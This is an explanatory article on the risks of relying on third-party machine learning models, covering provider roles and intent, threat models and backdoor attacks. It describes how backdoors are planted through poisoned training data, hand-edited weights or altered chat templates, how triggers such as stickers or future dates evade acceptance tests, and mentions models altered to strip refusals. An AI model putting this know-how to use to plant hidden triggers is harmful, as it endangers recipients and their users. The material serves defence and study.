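# Trusting third-party machine learning components: neutral providers, malicious providers and poisoned model releases

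## What does it mean to rely on a machine learning component made by someone else?

A machine learning model is software whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set during training, and only in small part from instructions that a person wrote. Making a good one takes a lot of data, computing power and skill, so most organisations that use machine learning get at least some of it from someone else. They may download a finished model, pay a contractor to train one, or send their data to a model that another company runs. Anything they get this way is a component. The party that makes, trains or serves it is the provider, and the party that depends on it is the recipient.

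Buyers of ordinary software face much the same situation, which security specialists have long studied as supply-chain risk. Machine learning adds the difficulty that the recipient of a model generally cannot read it.

### From training to deployment

To build a classifier that names the traffic sign in a photograph, a developer collects photographs, X, and gives each its correct label, producing a set of labels, Y. The classifier is a function F that takes a photograph and a long list of adjustable numbers, the weights ω, and returns a label. Training usually starts from random weights. The computer runs F on a batch of photographs, measures how far the answers are from the correct labels, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence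 Security*, write the aim as F(ω, X) ≈ Y. If training goes well, the classifier will also label new photographs correctly. Language models work on the same principle, except that the correct "label" is the next fragment of a text.

The developer can now either keep the weights and sell access to the model, or publish the weights on a model hub, a website where anyone can upload and download models. The largest hub is Hugging Face, which Nvidia is buying for $13 billion, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026) of an interview with its chief executive. Each model on the hub has a repository, in effect a folder. It usually contains the weight files, a "model card" in which the publisher explains what the model does and how to use it, and metadata such as the task and the required software library (Wu, Yang and colleagues, *Learning From the Best*, 2026). Many repositories also hold a configuration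 file.

A recipient downloads the folder, often with a single line of code. The recipient may run the model as it is, but very often fine-tunes it first by continuing the training on their own smaller data set. For example, a classifier made for American roads can be fine-tuned to recognize German signs. Finally, the recipient deploys the model in a product, where it receives inputs from the outside world.

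A downloaded model file may not come from the people who trained the model. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, examined Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found a new layer of intermediaries, who fine-tune well-known models, repackage them or compress them by storing each weight less precisely, and then upload the result. Among models created in the last year of those records, lmstudio-community, a group that republishes other people's models in converted form, had the largest share of downloads, at 16.4%. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that trains its own models, came second with 9.6%. Anyone who uses a converted copy relies on the converter as well as on the laboratory that trained the model.

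Some intermediaries openly change a model's behaviour. A search of Hugging Face for "abliterated", slang for a model modified to remove its refusals, returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. An unadvertised change would look no different to the recipient, because either way the model is a file of numbers with some of them altered.

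Weights get most of the attention, but an outside component can take several forms, and they differ in how much the recipient can examine.

| Component | What the recipient gets | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A large file of numbers | Every number, and the model's behaviour |
| Adapter | A small file of extra weights that changes how an existing model behaves | The same, but only the combination shows the effect |
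| Model code | Program files that define the model's structure and load it | The source text |
| Configuration file | Settings for the model and the software around it | The text of the settings |
| Training service | A model that a contractor trained to order | The finished weights, but seldom the training itself |
| Hosted model | Answers over a network | Inputs and outputs only |

Security researchers call inspection white-box when the recipient has the model's parameters, or weights, and black-box when the recipient can only send inputs and see the outputs. A model whose weights anyone can download is called open-weight, while a hosted model is usually closed.

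### A stop sign with a sticker

Suppose a company obtains a sign classifier and tests it on 1,000 ordinary photographs. The classifier labels 960 correctly, so its clean accuracy, meaning its accuracy on ordinary inputs, is 96%, and the company is satisfied. But somebody has trained the classifier to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it has a small yellow sticker on it. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the sticker is its trigger. The attacker tests the classifier on 200 photographs of stop signs with the sticker, and it labels 190 of them as speed limit signs, so the attack success rate is 95%.

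These numbers are invented, although the BadNets experiments of 2017 produced a real classifier much like this one. The two percentages come from different sets of photographs. The company's test set contains no stickers, so the company can't infer anything about the 95% from its 96%, and a classifier without a backdoor might score the same. An attack success rate also means little without a baseline. A classifier without a backdoor will misread a few stickered signs too, because the sticker covers part of the sign.

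Such behaviour can get into a model in two broad ways. Whoever controls the training can build it in directly. An outsider without that control can tamper with the examples an honest developer collects, for instance by altering pictures on a public website, so that the developer unknowingly trains the backdoor into the model. This second method is called data poisoning, though papers define "poisoning" differently. Grosse and colleagues use the word only for attacks that lower a model's accuracy in general, and treat backdoors as a separate class. The US standards agency NIST, in a taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), lists backdoor poisoning as one of several kinds of poisoning.

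A backdoor is also easy to confuse with evasion. In evasion, an attacker alters an input to exploit a weakness left by ordinary training, whereas a backdoor is a weakness that somebody put there, already knowing the input that triggers it. Vassilev and colleagues mention well-known cases of evasion in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Nobody had tampered with those models, and a company that trains everything itself can suffer the same attack.

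### Why nobody can simply read the weights

People have hidden functions in ordinary programs too, but programmers write source code for each other as well as for the machine. If a conventional program were designed to misread stop signs with stickers on them, it would have to contain a test for the sticker and an instruction that depends on the result. An attacker can disguise that test or bury it in a large code base, and reviewers may miss it, but they have something definite to look for and can trace what each instruction does.

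CBS News describes a model's weights as "billions of numerical parameters". Each unit in a neural network multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results, as in 0.8a − 1.3b + 0.2c. It passes on the sum, typically only if the sum is positive, to further layers of units that do the same. A reviewer can't tell from the value −1.3 whether it has anything to do with a sticker or a sign. The same weight affects how the model handles a great many photographs, and a backdoor can consist of small changes spread across weights that the model also uses for its legitimate task. Even an honest developer can't tell the reviewer what −1.3 is for, because no person chose it.

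The number of parameters also makes a model hard to inspect, though this is the lesser problem. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, found that those with seven to nine billion parameters account for a third of all downloads. A person reading one number per second would need about 220 years to read seven billion of them, and would learn almost nothing about what the model does. Researchers can analyse weights with software, and this sometimes exposes a planted backdoor, but the work is closer to forensic testing than to code review.

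A cautious recipient of software can also build the program from its published source code and compare the result with the file the provider supplied. The equivalent for a model would be to train it again, which requires the original data, the full training procedure and the money to run it. Providers of open-weight models rarely release the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for a data recipe, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one. Longpre and colleagues calculated that models whose developers disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

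### What a threat model contains

The value of a check depends on what the attacker can do. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which states who might attack a system, by what means and to what end. Grosse and colleagues divide the attacker's side into knowledge, capabilities and goal. Knowledge is what the attacker can observe, such as the training data or the weights, and capabilities are what the attacker can alter or submit. The goal may be to make the system useless (an attack on availability), to corrupt particular outputs while leaving normal performance intact (integrity), or to extract secrets such as the training data (confidentiality). A backdoor is an attack on integrity. Vassilev and colleagues also sort attacks by the type of AI system and by the stage of its life at which the attack takes place. The stage matters for third-party components because the decisive act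 may happen before the recipient has heard of the model.

A threat model has to describe the defender as well as the attacker. In the traffic sign case, the attacker trained the classifier, knows the trigger and wants one specific error, but may not know how the recipient will fine-tune the model. The recipient has the weights, so it can run any test and train the model further, but it did not observe the original training and does not know whether there is a trigger or what it looks like. Changing any of these assumptions changes the problem. If the provider hosts the classifier and returns only labels, the recipient can no longer inspect or retrain the model. If the attacker is an outsider who planted photographs on the web, the recipient may have an honest provider that can search its own data for them. A defence that works under one threat model may be useless under another, so a claim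 that a method "detects backdoors" means little without a stated threat model.

Grosse and colleagues point out that attackers act only when they expect to gain more than they spend, and that defenders pay for a protection only if it costs less than the loss they expect without it.

Grosse and colleagues mainly object that researchers tend to assume attackers can do more than they can in practice. Of 32 academic papers on backdoors in an earlier review, 20 assumed that the attacker could alter between 10% and 30% of the training data. But when Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about their own systems, only 6.6% said that third parties could access the training data. The figure fell to 4.7% when they counted only systems to which outsiders could also submit inputs, as an attacker must to present the trigger. These figures understate the exposure somewhat, because data from public sources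 may have been corrupted before a company collected it. Even so, attackers seem to have few opportunities to tamper directly with a company's own training data. Ready-made models give them many more, since an attacker who has already corrupted a model doesn't need access to the recipient's data.

### How common the reliance is

In the same survey, which ran from April to July 2023 and drew 271 practitioners, 48.1% said they fine-tune third-party models, and only 24.3% said they use none. These percentages are rough because the respondents were volunteers recruited largely through LinkedIn and other online communities, and about three quarters of their companies had headquarters in North America or Europe. The figures are also dated, since most of the growth in open-weight models came after the survey.

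Later surveys put the share higher, but they asked different questions of different people, so the figures do not show a trend. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, *Open source in the age of AI*, 63% of respondents said their organisation used an open source AI model. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports on a May 2026 survey, run with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. Of these developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Many who used open models may have been trying them rather than depending on them, since only 51% ran them in production, or about 40% of the whole sample.

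The American telephone company AT&T runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models, which it fine-tunes on its own data, and aims for 70% within a year, according to Infostart's *Meginoghat a nagy AI-cégek egyeduralma?* (2026), a Hungarian news item that draws on the Financial Times. Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many different models. The same item reports that open-weight models handled 56% of the text that went through the gateway in August 2026, up from 7% the previous December.

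Downloads from the hub have also risen steeply. Lambert and Brand put cumulative downloads of the models they track at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the figure a year earlier. Their methods section gives a total of more than 3 billion, so the increase is more certain than the total. Download counts are also a poor measure of reliance. They go up each time automated software tests fetch the same small model, but a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers from its own machines adds only one download.

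Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 of the 851,000 models in their main sample accounted for about half of the downloads. Developers also build new models from popular ones. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the family made by the Chinese company Alibaba. A fault in such a widely used model could reach many recipients who never chose it directly.

Hardly anyone has tried the models at the other end. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models, according to the hub's autumn figures, reported by the Chinese news site IT之家 in *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026). Wu and colleagues examined 967,002 models that were at least six months old and of substantial size in February 2026, and only 66,909 had at least two "likes" from users. Even a model's popularity would be weak evidence that it is safe, because the popular models tended to have longer model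 cards, with more code examples and more links to papers, and the publisher writes all of that text.

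## What separates a neutral provider from a malicious one?

Because publishers write their own model cards, a recipient has to judge the publisher before relying on one. That judgment depends on the publisher's position and its intent, which are easy to confuse. Position is the publisher's role: whether it supplied data, trained the model, wrote the code that loads it, runs the hub, re-uploaded somebody else's files, or hosts the finished model. This role limits what a party can see and change, while intent determines what it does within those limits. A large hub could replace any file it stores, but hardly anyone suspects it of doing so. Someone who re-uploads a single model has far less power but may well use it to tamper with that model.

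A neutral provider does the agreed work and intends no harm, although it may pass on a component that others have tampered with. A malicious provider deliberately delivers a component built to harm the recipient or the recipient's users. "Neutral" is more a convenient label than an established term. Researchers write of "benign", "honest", "trusted" or "semi-honest" parties, and these terms do not all mean the same thing.

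What researchers assume about a provider often depends on their topic. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 120 studies of language models offered as a service. According to the review, researchers who study cryptographic protection assume a curious provider, while those who study jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its own rules) assume a malicious user and an honest provider. Those who study model theft treat the provider as the victim.

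### Semi-honest and malicious parties in cryptography

The closest thing to a standard vocabulary comes from cryptographic protocols in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their data. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) divides the participants into three kinds. An honest participant follows the agreed steps. An honest-but-curious participant also follows them, but tries to learn private information from the data it handles. A malicious participant may depart from the steps to get what it wants. Other papers call honest-but-curious participants "semi-honest" or "passive", and malicious ones "active".

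These terms fit machine learning components just partly. A semi-honest party threatens only confidentiality, whereas the recipient of a downloaded model worries mostly about integrity. A provider that is merely curious does no harm to a hospital that runs the model on its own machines and sends nothing back, but it is a serious threat to one that sends patient notes to a hosted model.

The terms also describe conduct, not motive. If an attacker takes over a laboratory's account and uploads altered weights under its name, the laboratory has departed from the protocol in the cryptographer's sense, even if everyone who works there is honest. Cryptographers call such a party corrupted, regardless of how it happened.

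A party can also follow every step of a protocol and still supply false data. *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications* excludes this kind of poisoning and assumes that data owners supply well-formed inputs. *Distributed HDMM* (2025), a system for gathering statistics about private data, assumes that corrupted parties may change their inputs, messages and outputs. It keeps the honest participants' data secret but cannot guarantee a correct result once the central server is corrupted. That may suit a company that collects usage statistics, but it would not suit the recipient of a model, who wants a correct result above all.

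A claim of security against the model provider can therefore be weaker than it seems. *MOZAIK* (2026), a design for analysing data from connected devices without exposing it, assumes that an attacker who controls the model provider is semi-honest, meaning that the attacker still follows the protocol. A provider free to alter its model could choose weights that reveal users' data, but the design treats this as out of scope. The assumption is reasonable for the problem *MOZAIK* addresses, but it excludes the kind of provider that a recipient of third-party weights has most reason to fear.

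*A Trust-Network-Based Federated Learning Framework for Multi-Center Aging Clock Prediction* (2026) proposes an account of trust that suits third-party components better. Written for medical centres that train a model jointly, it treats trust as a relation between the sender and receiver of a particular message. The sender is responsible for authenticity and the receiver for confidentiality. A laboratory that publishes weights would be responsible to its recipients for their authenticity. A host that receives patient notes would be responsible for keeping the notes confidential and for the authenticity of the answers it returns, so a user could reasonably trust it to do one and not the other.

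### What each position allows

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Learning*, describe three situations in which a developer gives up control over part of the training.

When a developer trains on a third-party data set, an attacker can alter only the data. The developer controls everything else and can clean the data before using it.

A developer who hires a third-party platform to train a model sends it the data, the model's structure and the training schedule. During training, the platform can change the data and the schedule without the developer noticing, but not the structure. The developer can still modify the returned model, for instance by fine-tuning it on a small clean data set.

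A developer who adopts a finished third-party model faces an attacker who may have controlled its training data, training process and structure. The developer still decides how to use the model and can, for example, process each image before passing it to the model. The developer can also modify the model unless it is hosted by a third party.

The attacker has more power in each successive situation, and the defender has less. As Li and colleagues point out, a platform or a model provider can also carry out any attack that needs only control of the data. Defences carry over in the opposite direction, so one that works on a finished model also helps a developer who only bought data. But a recipient who downloads a model cannot use the many defences that work by cleaning the training set. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI agents, with separate threat models for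 an attacker who supplies recorded examples of an agent at work and one who releases finished weights.

One problem with the ordering is that it groups downloaded models with hosted ones. A hosting company also runs the software that handles each request and can change the model between requests, whereas someone who publishes a file cannot change the copies that recipients have already downloaded.

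An attacker can put a backdoor into a model without having trained it. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) showed in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker can do this by editing a finished model's weights directly, with a few samples of similar data and no access to the original training set. Anyone who handles the model file before it reaches the recipient can therefore be nearly as dangerous as the party that trained the model.

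Hong and colleagues list several ways this could happen. An insider could edit the weights of a company's existing model. An outsider could take a published model, add a backdoor and upload the result to a hosting service. A company that sells training could tamper with the model it delivers, or subcontract the training to a benign firm and alter the model before passing it on. In that last case, the firm that did the training has clean data, honest staff and accurate logs, so an auditor inspecting it would find nothing wrong. The recipient, whose contract is with the middleman, may not know that the firm exists.

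A malicious middleman may not even need to change a model's weights. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) considers a redistributor who changes only the chat template, a short piece of text packaged with a language model that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. This attacker needs no access to the training data or the recipient's systems, only the ability to publish on a platform from which people download models. The attack can then also reach the users of applications built on the altered package.

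Most parties count on model-sharing platforms for protection. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026), which deals with small add-ons that steer a language model's behaviour, treats the platform as the defender between a malicious publisher and users who choose an add-on by its description without checking it. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, describe a more circular arrangement across model-hosting platforms. Users trust the platform's default settings, the platform trusts contributors to publish safely, and contributors expect the platform to verify files and isolate dangerous code, so each party can leave the checking to another.

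Siddiq and colleagues also divide publishers by intent. They assume two kinds of adversary, a malicious developer who uploads a model with harmful code and an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's password or access token. They also describe a contributor who means no harm but publishes unsafe code out of ignorance, for example with a password written into it. Their study covers code that runs when someone loads a model, not backdoors in the weights, but the division works equally well for weights. It is unusual in including careless contributors.

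### Schemes that separate the two questions

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attackers who cooperate, come closest to treating position and conduct as independent. They write a threat model as a list of seven sets:

TM = (Obj, Role, Cap, Opt, K_M, I, K_D)

Obj is what the attacker wants, such as a backdoor or a copy of private training data. Role is the attacker's position, which is one of eight: data owner, data provider, code provider, model provider, model trainer, model owner, service provider or client. Cap is the attacker's conduct, which is either honest-but-curious or malicious. The remaining sets cover whether the attacker adapts to the model's answers (Opt), how many queries the attacker can send (I), and what the attacker knows about the model (K_M) and the data (K_D).

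In principle, any role can go with either kind of conduct, but in practice the attacker's aim narrows the choice. Duddu and colleagues list the minimum conduct that each attack requires. Planting a backdoor requires malicious conduct in every role that can do it. A client who wants to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data can stay honest-but-curious, because asking the model questions breaks no rule. The scheme has no category for a party that departs from the agreed procedure by accident, and no separate role for hubs and re-uploaders. It gives Hugging Face as an example of a model provider, although Hugging Face did not train most of the models it offers.

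Collusion, the survey's main subject, is a reason not to judge providers one at a time. A data supplier can poison a training set so that the model memorises more of it. Someone else who can only query the model can then recover private records more easily than either could alone.

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by what they can control, with little regard to who they are. The categories cover control of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or merely the ability to send queries. A hostile laboratory, a thief with the laboratory's password and an impersonator all count as having model control. This is convenient for anyone designing a defence, but of little help to a recipient choosing between providers. The taxonomy also excludes flaws that involve no attacker, such as ordinary inaccuracy,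 so a careless provider falls outside it. It leaves attacks that resemble conventional hacking to the field of cybersecurity, so it probably excludes the theft of a password too, although it covers the altered weights that the thief uploads.

### Providers that cut corners

A host that secretly runs a cheaper model than the one its customer pays for is hard to place in any of these schemes. It doesn't do the agreed work, so it isn't neutral, but it has no wish to harm anyone. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) gives several examples. The host may run the original model instead of the customer's fine-tuned version, or a smaller model trained to imitate it. It may also answer repeated questions with stored replies, without running the model.

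Zhou and colleagues define this breach without any reference to motive. Let M\* be the model in the contract and S whatever actually answers the requests. For every input x, they require that

D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε and c(S, x) = π(τ)

D measures how far apart the two models' answers are. Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, D compares the range of likely answers and how often each occurs. The allowance ε covers harmless numerical differences between machines. The second condition requires the charge c to equal the published price π for the amount of text, τ, that the service actually processed.

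Hosts seem to break the first condition fairly often. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the 31 access points, the answers differed measurably from those of the weights Meta had released. The audit cannot show why. Some hosts may have been saving money, while others may have compressed the model in good faith or misconfigured it.

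### Six kinds of provider

Position and intent combine in many ways, most of which a recipient will never need to distinguish. The six in the table below cover the differences that affect what the recipient can check. The fingerprint in the last column is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file.

| Case | Goal | Access | Knowledge | What the recipient can check |
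|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | To deliver what it promised | Its own data, training and files | Its own process, but not tampering hidden in data it collected | Behaviour, files, and records that are truthful as far as they go |
| Careless | The same | The same | Unaware of its own mistakes | Code and settings for known faults; the records may have gaps |
| Compromised | The provider means well; the attacker wants harm or profit | Whatever the stolen account, system or member of staff can reach | The attacker knows the trigger; the provider knows nothing of it | The published file against the provider's own copy, if the provider helps |
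| Self-interested | To save money at the customer's expense | The service it runs | What it really runs, and everything the customer sends | Answers against reference weights, if the recipient has them; rarely the bill |
| Malicious | To harm the recipient or its users | Everything it makes or serves | The trigger, and often the tests that recipients run | Behaviour and any files; the records may be false |
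| Impersonator | To cause harm under another's name | A copy of the real files and an account | The trigger, but usually not the training data | The account name and the fingerprint against those of the real provider |

Honest and careless providers are neutral. A compromised provider is also neutral, because its intentions have not changed. A rogue employee is best treated as a compromise too, because the managers still want to find the fault and can look for it. This reasoning does not apply if the managers would rather hide the fault.

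### One hospital and its language model

Suppose a hospital downloads an eight-billion-parameter language model from a laboratory's page on a hub. It fine-tunes the model on 20,000 old patient notes to draft discharge summaries for family doctors. Before using it, staff compare 500 drafts with the original notes and find that 490 list the medicines correctly.

If the laboratory is honest, the ten errors are ordinary. It will say truthfully what it trained on, but it cannot promise that nobody planted anything in the web pages it collected. If the laboratory is merely careless, the weights may be just as good, but the program that loads them contains a password that a developer forgot to remove. Anyone who downloads the model, including the hospital's programmers, can find the password by reading the code.

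Suppose somebody does find it, logs in as the laboratory and replaces the weights. The new version leaves blood thinners out of the summary whenever a note mentions a certain clinic. The page and the publisher's name are genuine. The hospital repeats its test and again gets 490 out of 500, because none of the test notes mentions that clinic. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both the training data and the later inputs. In this case, though, the attacker doesn't need to control the hospital's inputs, because doctors will mention the clinic in their normal work. The laboratory could discover the swap quickly by comparing the published file with its own copy.

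Now suppose the laboratory planted the backdoor itself. The weights could be identical to those the thief uploaded, but this time the laboratory's own copy matches the published one, because both contain the backdoor. Asking for the training data may not help either. *Trusting What You Cannot See* describes a malicious employee who adds the backdoor examples before training and removes them afterwards, and a malicious laboratory could clean its records in the same way.

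An impersonator would copy the laboratory's model, add the same backdoor and publish it from an account with a nearly identical name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists uploads disguised as legitimate resources as one of the two main ways a malicious model reaches its victims, along with direct delivery, for example by email. If the impersonator claims the copy is exact, the hospital can disprove this by comparing its fingerprint with the one on the laboratory's website. But if the impersonator claims it is a compressed or "optimised" version, a mismatch doesn't show that it is malicious, because honest intermediaries routinely publish converted copies and their fingerprints differ from the original's too.

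Finally, the hospital may pay a hosting company to run the model. At busy times the company substitutes a compressed copy, which unintentionally raises the number of wrong medicine lists from ten in 500 to twenty. The hospital still has its own weights, so it can send the same notes to both versions and compare the answers statistically. Zhou and colleagues report that a published test of this kind, with about ten samples per prompt, had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it would typically detect a real change about three times out of four. The hospital cannot check the whole bill this way. Its notes also now pass through the company's computers, so for the first time it has reason to worry about a provider that is only curious.

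### Should a recipient assume the worst?

The thief, the hostile laboratory and the impersonator can all deliver the same file. This is the best reason for a recipient to ignore intent and treat every provider as malicious. The recipient can't see a provider's motives, and they can change after the download, for instance when a company gets new owners. A defence that withstands a malicious provider should also withstand a careless one, since a malicious provider can imitate any mistake.

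That reasoning works for a complete defence, such as a proof that the host ran exactly the model in the contract. Most checks available to recipients are much narrower. A tool that searches weights for a trigger will not detect a password in the loading code or a shortage of notes about children in the laboratory's training data. A hospital that spends its whole budget on detecting sabotage may miss the faults that honest providers make.

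Assuming that a provider is malicious also usually means more computation. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025), a review of methods that keep data hidden during computation, calls the malicious threat model more realistic than the semi-honest one, but often more difficult. Most studies in the field adopt the semi-honest model, which usually allows more efficient protocols, though even these can be very slow. Zhou and colleagues cite one that needed about five minutes per token, or fragment of text, to run a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token summary would take 25 hours. The protocol would keep the patient's note secret from parties that follow the rules, but it would not stop a backdoor in the weights from working.

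Hardware protection is far less demanding. On Nvidia's Hopper processors, a mode that shields a computation from whoever operates the machine adds less than 7% overhead to most language model queries. But the hospital cannot switch it on. Zhou and colleagues assessed 50 defences and found that customers or application developers can deploy 20 of them without the provider's help, but none of those 20 is a cryptographic or hardware protection. A recipient that believes its host is malicious would have to ask that same host to install the protection, and would remain unprotected if the host refused, though the refusal might be informative.

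Treating every provider as malicious also discards useful evidence. The fingerprint on the laboratory's website is the quickest way to expose a false copy, though it is worthless if the laboratory built the backdoor. A neutral provider wants to find the fault and has data and earlier versions that the recipient will never see, so a recipient that discounts everything the provider supplies loses that help. Applied consistently, the assumption rules out all third-party models, and even an organisation that trains its own would depend on other people's data and software.

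The worst-case assumption is easier to defend as a rule for designing the system around the model. Vassilev and colleagues advise treating models as untrusted components and building applications so that an attacker who controls the models' outputs can do less damage. They leave each organisation to decide how much risk to accept, since that depends on the use. The hospital could let the model draft summaries but not alter patient records, block its internet access, and have a pharmacist compare every list of medicines with the prescriptions. The pharmacist's time costs money and may use up much of what the model was supposed to save. But the pharmacist can notice a missing medicine without knowing who trained the model or why it left the medicine out, and will also catch many of the ordinary errors in an honest laboratory's model.

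## What can a malicious provider do, and what access does it need?

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out what Hong and colleagues call the original threat model for attacks through the model supply chain. In its basic form, a recipient hires a provider to train a model. The recipient sends a training set and a description of the model's structure, such as the number and size of its layers, and the provider sends back weights. The recipient does not fully trust the provider, so it holds back some labelled examples, D, and tests the model on them. If A is accuracy and ω′ the returned weights, the recipient accepts the model only if

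A(ω′, D) ≥ a\*

The threshold a\* might come from the contract, from experience with similar tasks, or from a simpler model that the recipient trained itself.

A malicious provider has two goals. Its weights, ω_adv, must pass this test. They must also produce a different answer from an honestly trained model whenever the input contains the trigger. If P(x) = 1 means that input x contains the trigger, and ω_hon stands for honestly trained weights, the second goal is

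F(ω_adv, x) ≠ F(ω_hon, x) for every x with P(x) = 1

In a targeted attack, the provider also chooses which wrong answer the model gives, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer.

The provider can do anything during training, including adding examples, mislabeling them, changing the training settings or writing the weights by hand. But it never sees the test data D, so it cannot tailor the model to D and has to keep accuracy high on ordinary inputs in general. It also cannot change the model's structure, so it has to make a network that the recipient designed only for the ordinary task respond to the trigger as well. If it could change the structure, it might add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first.

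### Digits and traffic signs

Ordinary networks had enough capacity to learn both their intended task and the attacker's. Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits, on which their honest model had an error rate of 0.50%. They trained a second model with the same structure to read each digit as the next one up when the picture had a small bright mark in the bottom right corner. This model misread 0.48% of ordinary pictures, slightly fewer than the honest model, and gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked ones. They also trained 90 models that each misread one particular digit as another when the mark was present. On ordinary pictures, none of these had an error rate more than 0.17 percentage points above the honest model's.

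They then trained a detector on 8,612 images of American road signs to distinguish three kinds of sign. The trigger was a picture about the size of a Post-it note, placed near the bottom of a stop sign.

| Trigger | Accuracy, ordinary signs | Accuracy, ordinary speed limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limit signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not measured |
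| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A recipient that set a\* at 85% would have accepted all four models on their average accuracy. But every backdoored model was worse at recognising ordinary speed limit signs, and the one with the bomb trigger lost 12 points. A recipient that set a separate threshold for each kind of sign might have rejected that model, but would have had no reason to suspect sabotage, because honestly trained models have weak spots too.

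In another version, the yellow square made the model choose a wrong label at random. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. The square also reduced the accuracy of a model without the backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the sticker alone accounts for a small part of the drop. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it. The backdoored model labelled it a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical object can act as the trigger, though a single photograph cannot show how reliably it works on the road. Some of the backdoor's effect remained after they retrained a backdoored model on Swedish signs.

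Grosse and colleagues criticize researchers for assuming that attackers have too much access to the training data. This criticism hardly applies to a provider hired to do the training, because the provider holds all of the data and can alter as much of it as it wants.

### Why a good test result says so little

Suppose the trigger turns up by chance in a fraction p of ordinary inputs. A test on n independent inputs then includes at least one trigger with probability

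1 − (1 − p)^n

If each test input has a one-in-a-million chance of containing the trigger, a recipient who tests 10,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of encountering it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million test inputs, each with a correct label to compare against.

A tester may also encounter the trigger without noticing it. A model with 90% accuracy gets about 1,000 of 10,000 test inputs wrong, so one more misread stop sign would not stand out. In the digit experiments p was zero, because Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner was always dark in the original pictures, so no number of those pictures would have set off the backdoor.

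Under this formula, the recipient has a better chance of finding a trigger that occurs naturally. Suppose one note in 2,000 mentions the clinic that makes the hospital's model leave out blood thinners. A test of 500 notes would have only a 22% chance of including the clinic, but a test of 10,000 would have a more than 99% chance. The attacker therefore has to choose between a rare trigger, which testing is unlikely to find but somebody has to put in front of the model, and a common one, which works without further effort but which a large and careful test may find. Using a future date as the trigger avoids this problem, because p is zero for every test before that date and one for every input afterwards.

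### Editing the weights

Gu and colleagues allowed their attacker to set weights by hand, but they inserted their backdoors by adding examples containing the trigger to the training data. Hong and colleagues edited the weights directly. Across four image data sets and four network structures, their edited models gave the attacker's chosen answer on at least 96% of inputs containing the trigger and lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy. About 100 examples of similar data were enough to find which parts of a network the attacker could alter without harming ordinary performance.

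The main advantage of editing a model's weights over poisoning its training data is control. An attacker who poisons data has to accept whatever weights training produces, including side effects that a detector might pick up, while one who edits the weights can choose them to evade a particular detector. Hong and colleagues argue from this that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can work around it. They compare the problem to automatically finding every malicious fragment in a compiled program. This is an argument by analogy, not a proof, although cryptographers have since constructed backdoors that they prove undetectable under certain assumptions.

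Hand editing may work less well than these results suggest. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, tried the method on another network. The best of their 50 attempts produced a model that was 77.0% accurate on ordinary images, against 81.4% for a clean model, and that still labelled about a fifth of the triggered images correctly. A backdoor inserted by poisoning the training data did better on both measures.

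All of these networks were small by current standards. More recently, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering the built-in memory that some new language models use to retrieve learned information. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the attack changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters in one controlled experiment. Although that would be 1.6 million parameters in a model with eight billion, they would be hard to find among the rest.

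### Choosing the structure

A cautious recipient might discard the provider's weights and train the same structure from scratch on its own data, which removes any backdoor stored in the weights. This may not be enough if the provider also wrote the code that defines the structure, because the attacker can then control the structure itself, a possibility that Gu and colleagues ruled out.

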